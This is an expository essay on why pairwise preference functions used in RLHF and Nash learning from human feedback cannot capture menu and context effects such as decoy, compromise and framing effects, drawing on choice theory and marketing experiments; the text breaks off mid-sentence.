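# Menu and Context Effects That Pairwise Preference Functions Cannot Represent

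## What does a pairwise preference function assume about human judgment?

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit its readers. Much of this adjustment relies on comparisons in which an annotator, either a person or another language model standing in for one, reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard family of methods, turns large numbers of these picks into a training signal. This requires a theory, usually a very simple one, of how each pick reflects the annotator's judgment.

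The simplest theory gives each response one score. Since about 2023, some researchers have argued that one score is not enough, because a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They replace the score with a function that takes two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first to the second. This function can represent circular preferences, but it still assumes that the preference between two responses does not depend on what else the annotator sees or how the question is worded.

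### From picks to scores

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response apologises and proposes a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. The annotator picks the polite response, and the dataset records a triple consisting of the prompt x, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l. It does not record the annotator's instructions, where each response appeared on the screen, or what the annotator had just read.

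RLHF then usually fits a Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Each response gets a score r(x, y), and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to". Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability close to one. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes winners' scores above losers'. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to a model of noisy choice, in which the annotator perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, this model gives exactly the same formula. Finally, developers train the policy, which is the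 language model viewed as a rule that gives every prompt a distribution over responses. They train it to increase its average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

An example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows how rigid the Bradley-Terry model is. Three responses have the scores 0, log 9 and log 2. The second beats the first with odds of 9 to 1 (probability 9/10), and the third beats the first with odds of 2 to 1 (probability 2/3). These two comparisons determine the remaining one, so the second must beat the third with odds of 9 to 2 (probability 9/11).

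A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a preference cycle because it gives each option a single score. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The log-odds of preferring one option to another is the difference between their scores, so the log-odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A always sum to zero. In a cycle all three would be positive, so they could not sum to zero.

Cycles are easy to produce, even from people whose own preferences are perfectly orderly. Munos and colleagues construct three annotators who rank three responses as follows:

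- the first ranks y₃ above y₁ above y₂;
- the second ranks y₂ above y₃ above y₁;
- the third ranks y₁ above y₂ above y₃.

Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. A randomly chosen annotator therefore agrees with each step of this cycle with probability 2/3. Given equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model assigns all three responses the same score, so it predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair instead of 2/3. Psychologists have long disputed whether single individuals also have circular preferences, but the argument for dropping the single score does not depend on the answer, since the labels usually come from many people. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) calls both pooled human judgments and language-model judges "routinely intransitive".

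### A function that takes two responses

A pairwise preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) gives, for a prompt x, the probability that people prefer response y to response y'. Munos and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers y. They impose one condition, antisymmetry:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x).

If 70 percent prefer y to y', then 30 percent prefer y' to y, and any response ties with itself at one half. No condition links one pair to another, so the function can represent the three-annotator cycle by assigning 2/3 to each pair in the cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two responses' scores.

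*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to obtain such a function. Developers can train a classifier on the labelled pairs or instruct an existing language model to compare the two responses. Neither method guarantees antisymmetry by itself. A language model processes one response before the other, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the order changes the prediction. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem, but they say the output remains "highly asymmetric".

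The general preference model with embeddings builds in antisymmetry. It represents each response as a vector instead of a score and computes the log-odds from two vectors with a fixed operation, so swapping the vectors flips the sign. Two dimensions are enough to represent a cycle. Suppose rock, scissors and paper sit on a circle, 120 degrees apart, and the log-odds of one over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Rock then has log-odds of about 0.87 over scissors, as does scissors over paper and paper over rock. Each beats the next about 70 percent of the time, and multiplying the log-odds by a large enough factor brings that figure arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Comparing K responses takes K passes through the language model, whereas a classifier that reads pairs needs a number of passes that grows with the square of K.

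### The Nash policy

Without scores, "train the policy to score highly" no longer means anything. Nor can developers always aim for the response that beats every other, since in a cycle there is none. Munos and colleagues borrow their answer from game theory and call the approach Nash learning from human feedback. For two policies π and π', let P(π ≻ π' | x) be the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) when y comes from π and y' from π'. The Nash policy is the one with the best worst case:

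π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

Antisymmetry fixes the value of this game at one half. A policy matched against itself wins exactly half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy does guarantee half. The Nash policy is therefore a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats more than half the time.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the calculation. Suppose a policy answers rock with probability a, paper with probability b and scissors with probability c, and a tie counts as half a win. Its win rate is a/2 + b against an opponent who always answers rock, b/2 + c against one who always answers paper, and c/2 + a against one who always answers scissors. Opponents who mix their answers need no separate check, because the win rate against them is a weighted average of these three. The three win rates always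 add up to 3/2, so the lowest cannot exceed 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only if all three are equal, which requires a = b = c = 1/3. A policy that always answers rock has a worst-case win rate of zero, against paper. When one response beats all others, the Nash policy always gives that response.

Munos and colleagues see an advantage in a policy that mixes responses. In another of their examples, three types of annotator generate a cycle among three responses. A policy trained on a Bradley-Terry reward gives only one response when the first type is slightly rarer than the other two, and switches entirely to a different response when that type is slightly more common. The Nash policy changes little. With the types at 31.3, 34.3 and 34.3 percent, it gives the three responses 34.3, 34.3 and 31.3 percent of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) questions whether a worst case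 against an adversary is the right target for a system that answers users and has no opponent, and calls the objective more pessimistic than reward-based training.

In practice, the algorithm only approximates the solution to the game. It samples one response from the current policy and another from a blend of the current policy and the starting model, and uses the preference function's probability for the pair as the reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the solution unique. On a text-summarisation task, a language-model judge preferred one policy trained this way to an RLHF baseline in about 60 percent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues do not conclude from this that their method is better, because the two policies learned from different underlying models, and the experiment shows little more than that the method runs.

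In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) list eight successors to this early work, including self-play preference optimization (SPPO) and iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO). Their own version adds an ordinary score difference to the vector model, so that one part of the function represents the overall ranking and the other represents the cycles. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to image generation and train two versions of Stable Diffusion against their own earlier outputs.

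The measured gains from dropping the single score vary widely. On RewardBench, a standard test of preference prediction, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 82.3 percent against 74.9 for Bradley-Terry with a two-billion-parameter base model, but only 91.9 against 90.6 with an eight-billion-parameter one. Such benchmarks do not isolate circular preferences, so the improvement could have other sources, such as a vector's ability to hold more information than a single number.

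### What the function leaves out

A pairwise preference function does not assume, as a Bradley-Terry model does, that preferences are transitive or that each response has a single score. But it still assumes that the prompt x and the two responses y and y' determine the probability that an annotator picks y over y'. Suppose that probability is really P(y ≻ y' | x, c), where c stands for the circumstances of the judgment. The function does not take c as an input, so it describes human judgment correctly only if c makes no difference or someone has fixed c at the value that matters.

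*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* treats the preference function's short list of inputs as a strength because, in the ideal case, the function does not depend on how developers sampled the responses for comparison. It may still depend on how the responses are shown to the annotator. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes the standard assumption as method-independence, meaning that different annotators, framings and contexts yield interchangeable judgments, and argues that four decades of cognitive science provide evidence against it. The paper criticizes the Bradley-Terry pipeline, but its criticism applies equally to a function that merely permits cycles.

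Zhang and colleagues showed that a pairwise function can learn circular preferences, but their experiment gives no evidence that a person who kept to one criterion would produce them. They trained a vector model and a Bradley-Terry model on four small datasets of circular preferences, with 216 to 363 instances each. The vector model predicted 100 percent of the preferences correctly, and the Bradley-Terry model between 50 and 62.9 percent. The most the Bradley-Terry model could have reached was about 67 percent, because no single ranking can agree with more than two of the three links in a cycle. The researchers built the cycles from a collection of responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They would label A above B because A was more honest, B above C because B was more helpful, and so on around the circle. The criterion changed from pair to pair but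 was not included in the model's input, so the circular preference the vector model learned was a set of ordinary rankings with the criterion labels missing.

Some vocabulary helps to separate the circumstances that could matter. The menu is the set of options from which someone makes a choice. Context is wider: everything besides the prompt and the two responses that can affect a judgment, including other options, earlier comparisons, wording and layout. (Papers on these methods often use "context" for the prompt itself, which is a different thing and which the function does take into account.) Three effects will matter most, and each is easy to picture in an annotation task:

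- A decoy effect would occur if annotators torn between a brief, clear answer and a thorough but dense one moved towards the thorough one after seeing a third answer that was just as dense and somewhat less thorough.
- A compromise effect would occur if a 300-word answer gained on a 100-word answer once a 900-word answer joined them and made it the middle option.
- A framing effect would occur if annotators favoured one summary when asked which of two to keep, and the other summary when asked which to discard.

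The first two are cases of menu dependence, in which a preference between two options changes with the other options in the menu. A pairwise preference function cannot express any of the three cases, because x, y and y' stay the same in each while the preference changes.

Menu and context effects that reverse a strict preference are also instances of non-expected-utility behaviour. Expected-utility theory describes an agent who assigns one fixed number to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Non-expected-utility behaviour means choices that no such agent would make. A preference cycle is one example, because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Another is choosing A when only A and B are offered but B when a decoy is added, unless the agent values A and B exactly equally. Real choices are noisy, and the conditions for noisy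 choice need to be stated more carefully.

Inconsistency can be present at one stage of training (the annotators, the labels, the fitted function, the trained policy) and absent at the next. In the three-annotator example, each person has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only in the pooled function. The Nash policy for that function mixes the three responses evenly, so it has no cycle. A policy that shows no inconsistency may therefore have been derived from inconsistent preferences at an earlier stage.

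A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the optimistic reading some support. In voting theory, the Nash policy is called a maximal lottery. When the synthetic data contained two responses, R and B, standard RLHF put nearly all its probability on B, the majority's choice. When a third response, G, was added, it switched to R. The maximal lottery stayed with B both times. So the game-theoretic objective can remove the dependence on a third option that arises when a single score has to summarise many comparisons. The simulation does not cover an annotator who would judge R against B differently with G on the screen. The labels for R and B would then change, and the objective would be computed from the changed labels.

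Replacing the score with a pairwise preference function may remove non-expected-utility behaviour from the system, or it may move that behaviour to a stage where no one is looking for it. Which of these happens depends partly on what a function of two responses can represent mathematically, and partly on how large and reliable menu and context effects are when people judge text.

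## Which departures from a single ranking can a pairwise function represent?

Decoy and compromise effects are differences between what people choose from two options and what they choose from three or more. To find out which of them a pairwise preference function can hold, one needs a description of choice that covers menus of every size. (From here on x, y and z stand for options. The prompt stays the same throughout, so it drops out of the notation.)

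A choice function takes a menu and returns the option that a person picks from it. Three options give four menus with at least two options ({x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}), so a choice function over them is a table with four entries. When choices are noisy or come from many people, each entry becomes a set of probabilities, where P(x | A) is the probability of picking x from menu A. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) calls the complete table a choice system. In general, the probabilities for one menu need not be related to those for another. A pairwise preference function contains only the two-option entries.

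### Conditions that tie one menu to another

The best-known restriction on such a table is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in the form that the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave it in the 1950s. For any two options x and y, and any two menus A and B that contain both,

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B).

If people pick x twice as often as y when they see only those two, they must still pick x twice as often as y when eight other options are present. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate Luce's central theorem. Provided that every option has some chance against every other, IIA holds if and only if each option a has a score α(a) such that, in every menu A,

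P(a | A) = e^α(a) / (sum of e^α(b) over all b in A).

Luce's formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when the menu has two options. A developer who fits Bradley-Terry scores to pairs can therefore use Luce's formula to predict choices from any larger menu. A pairwise preference function is defined only for pairs, so it makes no predictions for larger menus.

Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of picking an option that was already there. Luce's formula satisfies it, since a new option only adds a positive term to the denominator. So does any population in which each person has a fixed ranking and picks the highest-ranked option available, because a new option can lead people to switch to it, but not from one old option to another.

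Pooled choices can violate IIA even when each annotator's ranking stays the same across menus. The three annotators from the earlier example favour y₁ over y₂ by 2 to 1 when they see only those two. When they see all three responses, each annotator picks a different one, so the odds between y₁ and y₂ fall to 1 to 1. Regularity still holds, because adding the third response doesn't increase the share of choices that go to y₁ or y₂.

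A test that rejects IIA in pooled data may therefore have detected only disagreement between people. Seshadri and colleagues strongly reject IIA in two widely used choice datasets, SFWork and SFShop, but their framework treats the data as the choices of one individual, and a mixture of people with different fixed tastes could lead to the same rejection. If the same population judges both menus, however, no mixture of fixed rankings can make an option's share rise when another option is added. Regularity is the condition that rules out such a rise. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) shows that when people narrow the menu to a shortlist and then pick from it by Luce's formula, regularity holds for every possible assignment of scores exactly when the shortlists are those of a utility maximiser.

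For choices without noise, economists also use a condition called binariness, under which an option is chosen from a menu if and only if it would be chosen against each of the other options in turn. When this condition holds, anyone who knows all the pairwise choices can work out the choices from larger menus. A developer who collects only pairwise choices to learn which of many responses people would choose is relying on something like binariness.

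### Two ways for pairs and larger menus to disagree

Binariness can fail because the pairwise choices form a cycle, so that no option beats all the others and the condition gives no answer for the triple. A pairwise preference function can represent this cycle exactly. However, it cannot represent the failure that occurs when the pairwise choices fit a single ranking but people choose something other than the top-ranked option from the larger menu.

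Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, give a small example of menu dependence without a cycle:

- from {x, y} the person chooses x;
- from {x, z} the person chooses x;
- from {y, z} the person chooses y;
- from {x, y, z} the person chooses y.

The three pairwise choices contain no cycle and imply the ranking x, then y, then z. Only the choice from all three options departs from this ranking. Anyone who saw only the pairwise choices would conclude that this person has an ordinary utility function and would predict x from the full menu.

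Several familiar rules of thumb produce this pattern. One is to order the options along a line, such as from political left to right, and choose the median, taking the one further left when there are two medians. If x, y and z are in that order, the rule picks x from {x, y} and {x, z}, y from {y, z}, and y from {x, y, z}. An annotator who chose the response of middle length, and the shorter one when there were only two, would show a pure compromise effect.

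Another rule is never to choose the uniquely largest option. Suppose x, y and z are slices of cake, from smallest to largest, and a polite guest always takes the second largest on the plate. The guest takes x when the plate holds x and one other slice, but y when it holds all three, which fits the same pattern.

The remaining example is a story that Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner does not want snails, but takes their presence on the menu as evidence that the cook is good enough to make the steak worth ordering. Menu dependence therefore need not be a mistake. Similarly, in annotation, a third response might mention a date that exposes an error in x, and an annotator who had preferred x to y would then be right to prefer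 y.

Manzini and Mariotti studied people who decide by elimination, applying a fixed, ordered list of criteria and dropping inferior options at each step. They proved that no such list, however long, yields the pattern above. For the person to choose y, some criterion would have to eliminate x. But x beats both y and z in pairwise choices, so the first criterion that compares x with either of them must favour x. Therefore neither y nor z can eliminate x.

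The published version, *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (*American Economic Review*, 2007), turns this example into a general classification. Manzini and Mariotti imagine a commuter with three routes to work, some of which occasionally close. Suppose the commuter takes route A when all three are open. When only two are open, the commuter may take either one, so there are eight possible combinations of choices across the three pairs. In two combinations, A also beats both of the other routes, and the commuter behaves like a utility maximiser. In two more, the pairwise choices form a cycle. In the remaining four, one of the other routes beats both of its rivals in pairs, yet the commuter takes A when all three are open. Manzini and Mariotti call this last case the default route, and the pattern with x, y and z is an example of it.

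The classification uses two conditions. No Binary Cycles rules out circular choices among pairs, and Always Chosen requires that an option that beats every other member of a menu in pairs is also chosen from that menu. The standard test of rational choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), requires that someone who chooses a when b is available never chooses b when a is available. Manzini and Mariotti prove that any choice function that violates WARP also violates No Binary Cycles, Always Chosen, or both. Every departure from a single ranking in deterministic choice therefore includes a cycle among pairs, an option that wins every pair but is not chosen from the full menu, or both.

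A pairwise preference function can represent only the cycles, and those only partly. In the cyclic case, the commuter might check traffic before length. Route B has less traffic than C, but the commuter finds the other traffic comparisons too hard to make. C is shorter than A, and A is shorter than B. The commuter therefore chooses B over C, C over A, and A over B. When all three routes are open, B eliminates C on traffic, and A then beats B on length. The function can store the three pairwise choices, but not the choice of A from all three routes. Another commuter could make the same pairwise choices and still take B or C when all three are open.

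A cycle among pairs also guarantees that IIA fails in the triple. In any one menu, the odds of A to B, of B to C and of C to A multiply to 1, because each probability appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. In the three-annotator cycle, each of the pairwise odds is 2, so they multiply to 8, and no set of shares for the triple can preserve all three. Even when the pairwise odds do multiply to 1, IIA can still fail in the triple.

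Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64 percent of subjects produced at least one cycle among three options. Noise accounts for some of this. A person who flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

### A compromise effect in numbers

An invented example shows how completely the problem can hide from pairwise data. Let x be a 100-word answer, y a 300-word answer and z a 900-word answer to the same question. A large group of annotators judges them two at a time, with these results:

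P(x ≻ y) = 0.60, P(y ≻ z) = 0.60, P(x ≻ z) = 0.69.

A pairwise preference function can fit these data by assigning one number to each pair. The Bradley-Terry model also fits them. The odds of x over y and of y over z are both 1.5, so under the model the odds of x over z must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. Scores of 0 for z, log 1.5 for y and log 2.25 for x reproduce all three probabilities. No check on these data, including a test for cycles, would suggest that the single score had failed.

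The same annotators now see all three answers together and pick their favourite. Luce's formula turns the scores into weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 4.75, and the predicted shares follow by division. Suppose the actual shares are quite different:

| Answer | Share predicted by Luce's formula | Share in the invented triple | Highest share that regularity allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (100 words) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
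| y (300 words) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| z (900 words) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The last column gives each option's lower share across its two pairs. IIA fails because the odds of x to y are 3 to 2 in the pair but 3 to 5 in the triple. Regularity fails because y's share rises from 40 percent against x alone to 50 percent when z is added. The long answer attracts a fair number of votes, and the middle answer also gains.

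Fixed rankings cannot explain y's share of 0.50. They could explain x's fall from 0.60 to 0.30, although it looks more dramatic. A population of annotators with fixed rankings could produce the same three pairwise probabilities and a share for x as low as 0.29, if most of those who ranked y or z last ranked the other first. But no such population could give y more than 0.40, so some annotators must have preferred x to y when they saw the two alone and picked y over x when they also saw z. Such data would be evidence of menu dependence. *Context-Dependent Preferences*, a 1993 review by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, reports that enlarging a menu can raise an option's share, though it deals with choices in general, not with text.

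The majority choices here are x from {x, y}, x from {x, z}, y from {y, z} and y from {x, y, z}. This is Manzini and Mariotti's pattern with noise added.

A more flexible pairwise function would not help. A second group of annotators could have identical pairwise probabilities but choose from the triple in the shares that Luce's formula predicts. The best pairwise function is the same for both groups, so any rule that uses only this function must give both the same answer, even though their choices from the full menu differ. For instance, the Nash policy always gives x because x beats both of its rivals, but x is the most popular choice only in the group that follows Luce's formula.

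### How much the pairs leave open

Counting free parameters shows how quickly the gap grows. A menu of k options needs k − 1 numbers, since its probabilities add up to one. With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each needs a single number. Adding up the requirement over every menu with at least two options gives

n·2^(n−1) − 2^n + 1.

With four options, it takes 17 independent probabilities to describe choices from every menu: 6 for the six pairs, 8 for the four triples and 3 for the full menu. A pairwise preference function has only the 6 for the pairs. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so it has n − 1 independent numbers for n options, or 3 in this case. With ten options, the counts are 4,097 for all menus, 45 for a pairwise function and 9 for Bradley-Terry.

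Moving from scores to a pairwise function thus adds some freedom, but with ten options it still covers only about one percent of the table. The practical problem is smaller than this count implies, since real choices surely do not vary arbitrarily from one menu to the next. Seshadri and colleagues obtain a usable model with n(n−1) − 1 parameters by letting each option on the menu raise or lower the appeal of each other option. The count does show that the pairs do not determine the entries for larger menus, which are additional facts about people.

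The same is true of choices without noise. *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) counts 864 distinct choice functions on four options, treating two as the same if they differ only in the names of the options. Counted the same way, the pairwise choices form only four patterns. Once someone has made all six pairwise choices, four menus of three options and one menu of four remain, which leaves 3⁴ × 4 = 324 ways to complete the choice function. If the pairwise choices form a ranking, only one of the 324 picks the highest-ranked option from every menu. Elimination by a fixed list of criteria, which Manzini and Mariotti studied, can produce 15 of the 864.

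IIA cannot fail in a dataset made only of isolated pairs. It requires the odds of choosing x over y to be the same in every menu that contains both. If annotators see only two responses at a time, x and y appear together only in the menu {x, y}, so the condition holds whatever the annotators choose. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) makes the same observation about a strengthened version of IIA, which does not restrict choice data when only two options are available.

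Pairwise data can still count against IIA indirectly. If the odds around a triangle of pairs do not multiply to 1, Luce's formula cannot hold for the pairs and the triple together, so IIA would have to fail if all three options were offered at once. A poor Bradley-Terry fit is therefore much more informative than a good one, since the pairs in the invented example fit perfectly and y still gains when z is added. A pairwise model's success on held-out pairs does not support menu independence, because those pairs come from menus of the same size as the training pairs.

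Seshadri and colleagues prove a stronger version of this for their own model. If every choice in a dataset comes from menus of a single size, no amount of data can determine the model's parameters. Their example goes in the opposite direction, from a triple to its pairs. The three options have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, these shares fix every pairwise probability, and the leading option must beat each of the others with odds of 8 to 1. Without IIA, their model can match the same shares alongside any pairwise probabilities. Learning how the menu affects choice therefore requires data from menus of different sizes.

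### A utility theory with the same form as the Nash objective

Since a pairwise function allows cycles, it might seem to lie outside the theory of rational choice altogether. It has a close counterpart inside it. In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a generalisation of expected-utility theory for choices between lotteries. In place of the single number u(a) for each outcome, SSB utility assigns a number φ(a, b) to each ordered pair of outcomes, positive if the person prefers a and negative if the person prefers b. Two properties give the theory its name:

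- Skew-symmetry: φ(a, b) = −φ(b, a).
- Bilinearity: for lotteries p and q, φ(p, q) is the sum of p(a) q(b) φ(a, b) over all pairs of outcomes.

In Fishburn's *SSB utility theory* (1984), a person prefers lottery p to lottery q when the pairwise function φ(p, q) is positive. The theory keeps the continuity and convexity of expected utility but does not require transitivity or independence. Independence means that someone who prefers p to q also prefers a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r, for any third lottery r. Expected utility is the special case φ(a, b) = u(a) − u(b) (*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, 2026).

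To get from a pairwise preference function to SSB utility, subtract one half:

φ(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − 1/2.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) puts the preference probabilities in a matrix, where each entry and its mirror image add up to one. Subtracting one half from every entry makes each pair add up to zero, so the matrix becomes skew-symmetric. A policy is a lottery over responses. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes the probability that policy π beats policy π' as πᵀPπ', which is linear in each policy. So π beats π' more than half the time exactly when φ(π, π') > 0, and an agent with this φ prefers no other lottery to the Nash policy. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, point out that the minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists even without transitivity.

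The match is exact only when the objective omits the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty, which Hu and colleagues apply to both players in the game, is not linear in the policy.

The correspondence also shows that win rates can depart from expected utility even without a cycle. Suppose all annotators agree that response A is better than B and that B is better than C. A policy that gives A 55 percent of the time and C 45 percent of the time has a 55 percent win rate against a policy that always gives B. Now suppose both policies are diluted, so that each gives C half the time and follows its original rule the other half. The first policy then gives A 27.5 percent of the time and C 72.5 percent of the time, while the second splits evenly between B and C. With ties counting as half a win, the first policy's win rate is now 0.275 + 0.725 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 46 percent.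 This reversal violates independence, since an expected-utility maximiser could prefer either of the original policies but would have to keep the same preference after the dilution.

Brandl and Brandt mention the related Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, in which people with a transitive ranking of outcomes have cyclic preferences over lotteries when they compare lotteries by win rate. The final policy may show none of this. In the example, A beats everything, so the Nash policy gives A.

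SSB utility therefore departs from expected utility, and for independent lotteries it coincides with regret theory, in which people judge an outcome against what the alternative would have given them. But it does not permit menu dependence. Brandl and Brandt consider agents who choose from sets of lotteries that include all mixtures of their members, and they show that choosing the most preferred lotteries satisfies two consistency conditions. Under contraction, a lottery chosen from a set is also chosen from any subset that contains it. Under expansion, a lottery chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the set that combines them and their mixtures. They also prove the converse, that consistent choice of this kind always comes from some continuous and convex preference relation, transitive or not.

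An agent can be consistent in this sense even if adding an option greatly changes how often it gives each response. When only rock and scissors are available, the Nash policy always gives rock. When paper is added, the policy gives each of the three a third of the time, so the share of scissors rises from zero to a third and regularity fails. The agent's preferences haven't changed. Adding paper made the even mixture possible, and the agent prefers no other lottery to it. An observer who saw only the shares could easily mistake this for a decoy or compromise effect.

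Something similar can happen when a choice is made in stages. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A person who compares A with B, and then the winner with C, ends up with C, while a person who starts with B and C ends up with A. LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, compare ways of planning through such stages and find that the solutions coincide when preferences are transitive but can differ radically when they are not. The "context" in their title is the arrangement of the stages, and the preference between any two options stays fixed.

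SSB utility allows any pattern of signs across different pairs, including a cycle, but it gives each pair only one value. The example with the 300-word answer needs two. When annotators see only the pair, φ(x, y) is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, in favour of the short answer. When the 900-word answer is also present, 0.80 of annotators pick one of the two and only 0.30 pick the short one, so the same calculation gives 0.30/0.80 − 0.50, or about −0.13. To fit both values, φ would need the menu as a third argument.

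## How strong is the evidence for decoy and compromise effects?

The example with answers of 100, 300 and 900 words was invented, but the real experiments come mostly from marketing research and use products such as beers, cameras and batteries. Researchers usually split people at random into groups, show one group two options and another group the same two plus a third, and compare the share of people who choose each option. Random assignment makes tastes roughly equal across the groups, so a reliable rise in an original option's share violates regularity and can't be explained by people choosing from fixed rankings. If only the ratio between the original options' shares changes, the result violates IIA but not regularity.

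### Adding an option that almost nobody wants

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two numerical attributes. In one example, a six-pack at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 (the target) competes with a six-pack at $2.60 with a rating of 70 (the competitor). The decoy is a third six-pack at $1.80 with a rating of 40. It is clearly worse than the target, which has the same price and a higher rating, but not clearly worse than the competitor, which is more expensive.

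Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, although only about 2 percent of choices went to decoys. This violates regularity, which Luce had described five years earlier as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

When the new option takes almost no votes, any shift between the other two raises one of them above its earlier share, so chance alone would produce technical failures of regularity. The direction of the change therefore matters, and Huber and colleagues had predicted which option would gain.

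The decoy's position also mattered. Decoys that were worse on the target's weak attribute, such as a cheap beer of even lower quality, added 13 points. Decoys that matched the target on its weak attribute but were worse on its strong one added 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Lowering the decoy's quality further, from 40 to 30 in the beer example, made no difference on average.

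The effect was much smaller when the same people made both choices. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. About a fifth of their choices between target and competitor changed, and 63 percent of these changes went in the predicted direction. The target's share was 56 percent with the decoy and 53 percent without it. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their earlier choices, which would hide part of the effect. The result was only marginally significant in a stricter test that counted every choice of a decoy against the hypothesis.

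The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit choices involving a dominated option even when options are compared only in pairs. Suppose everyone prefers the target to the decoy, half prefer the target to the competitor, and 70 percent prefer the competitor to the decoy. No three scores fit these preferences, because the target's score would have to be infinitely far above the decoy's while both were a finite distance from the competitor's. A pairwise preference function can represent all three proportions.

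One explanation that Huber and colleagues consider is that people compare the options two at a time and pick the one with the most wins. This resembles choosing by Borda score, which is an option's average probability of being preferred to an opponent drawn from a stated distribution. Without the decoy, the target and competitor both score 0.5. With the decoy as an equally likely opponent, the target scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and the competitor scores (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.60. If this explanation is correct, the pairwise function is right about every pair, and the menu effect comes from how people combine the comparisons.

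Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposes instead that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can defend. He repeated the decoy experiment with 372 students. A $1.90 beer had a 31 percent share against a better one at $2.80. Its share was 43 percent when the menu also included a beer that it dominated, and 19 percent when the menu instead included a beer that the $2.80 one dominated. He promised half the students confidentiality and told the others that their class would evaluate their choices. The decoy effect was 17 points larger on average among students who expected an evaluation.

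Simonson also asked 21 graduate students to think aloud. One, who had rated distance as far more important than variety in choosing a supermarket, first picked the nearest. The student then noticed that one of the two more distant supermarkets was both closer and better stocked than the other. The student switched to it, although this advantage was irrelevant to how it compared with the nearest one.

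### Becoming the middle option

Simonson's paper also introduced the compromise effect. He tested it with televisions, apartments, calculators, mouthwash and calculator batteries. An option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle of the menu, and the increase was significant in nine of eleven cases. In a model that scored each option on its attributes, being in the middle multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 1.9. Dominating another option multiplied them by about 3.2 for students promised confidentiality.

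Most of these comparisons were between menus of three. For example, 48 percent chose a 16-function calculator when the others had 8 and 24 functions, and 26 percent when the others had 24 and 32. Its odds relative to the 24-function calculator also fell, which violates IIA but does not test regularity. Simonson did not predict that regularity would fail. A new extreme option also takes share from the option nearest to it, so the middle option can gain relative to its rival even as its own share falls.

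His battery experiment removed this complication by showing an option that nobody could choose. The real choice was between a battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2 percent chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4 percent chance:

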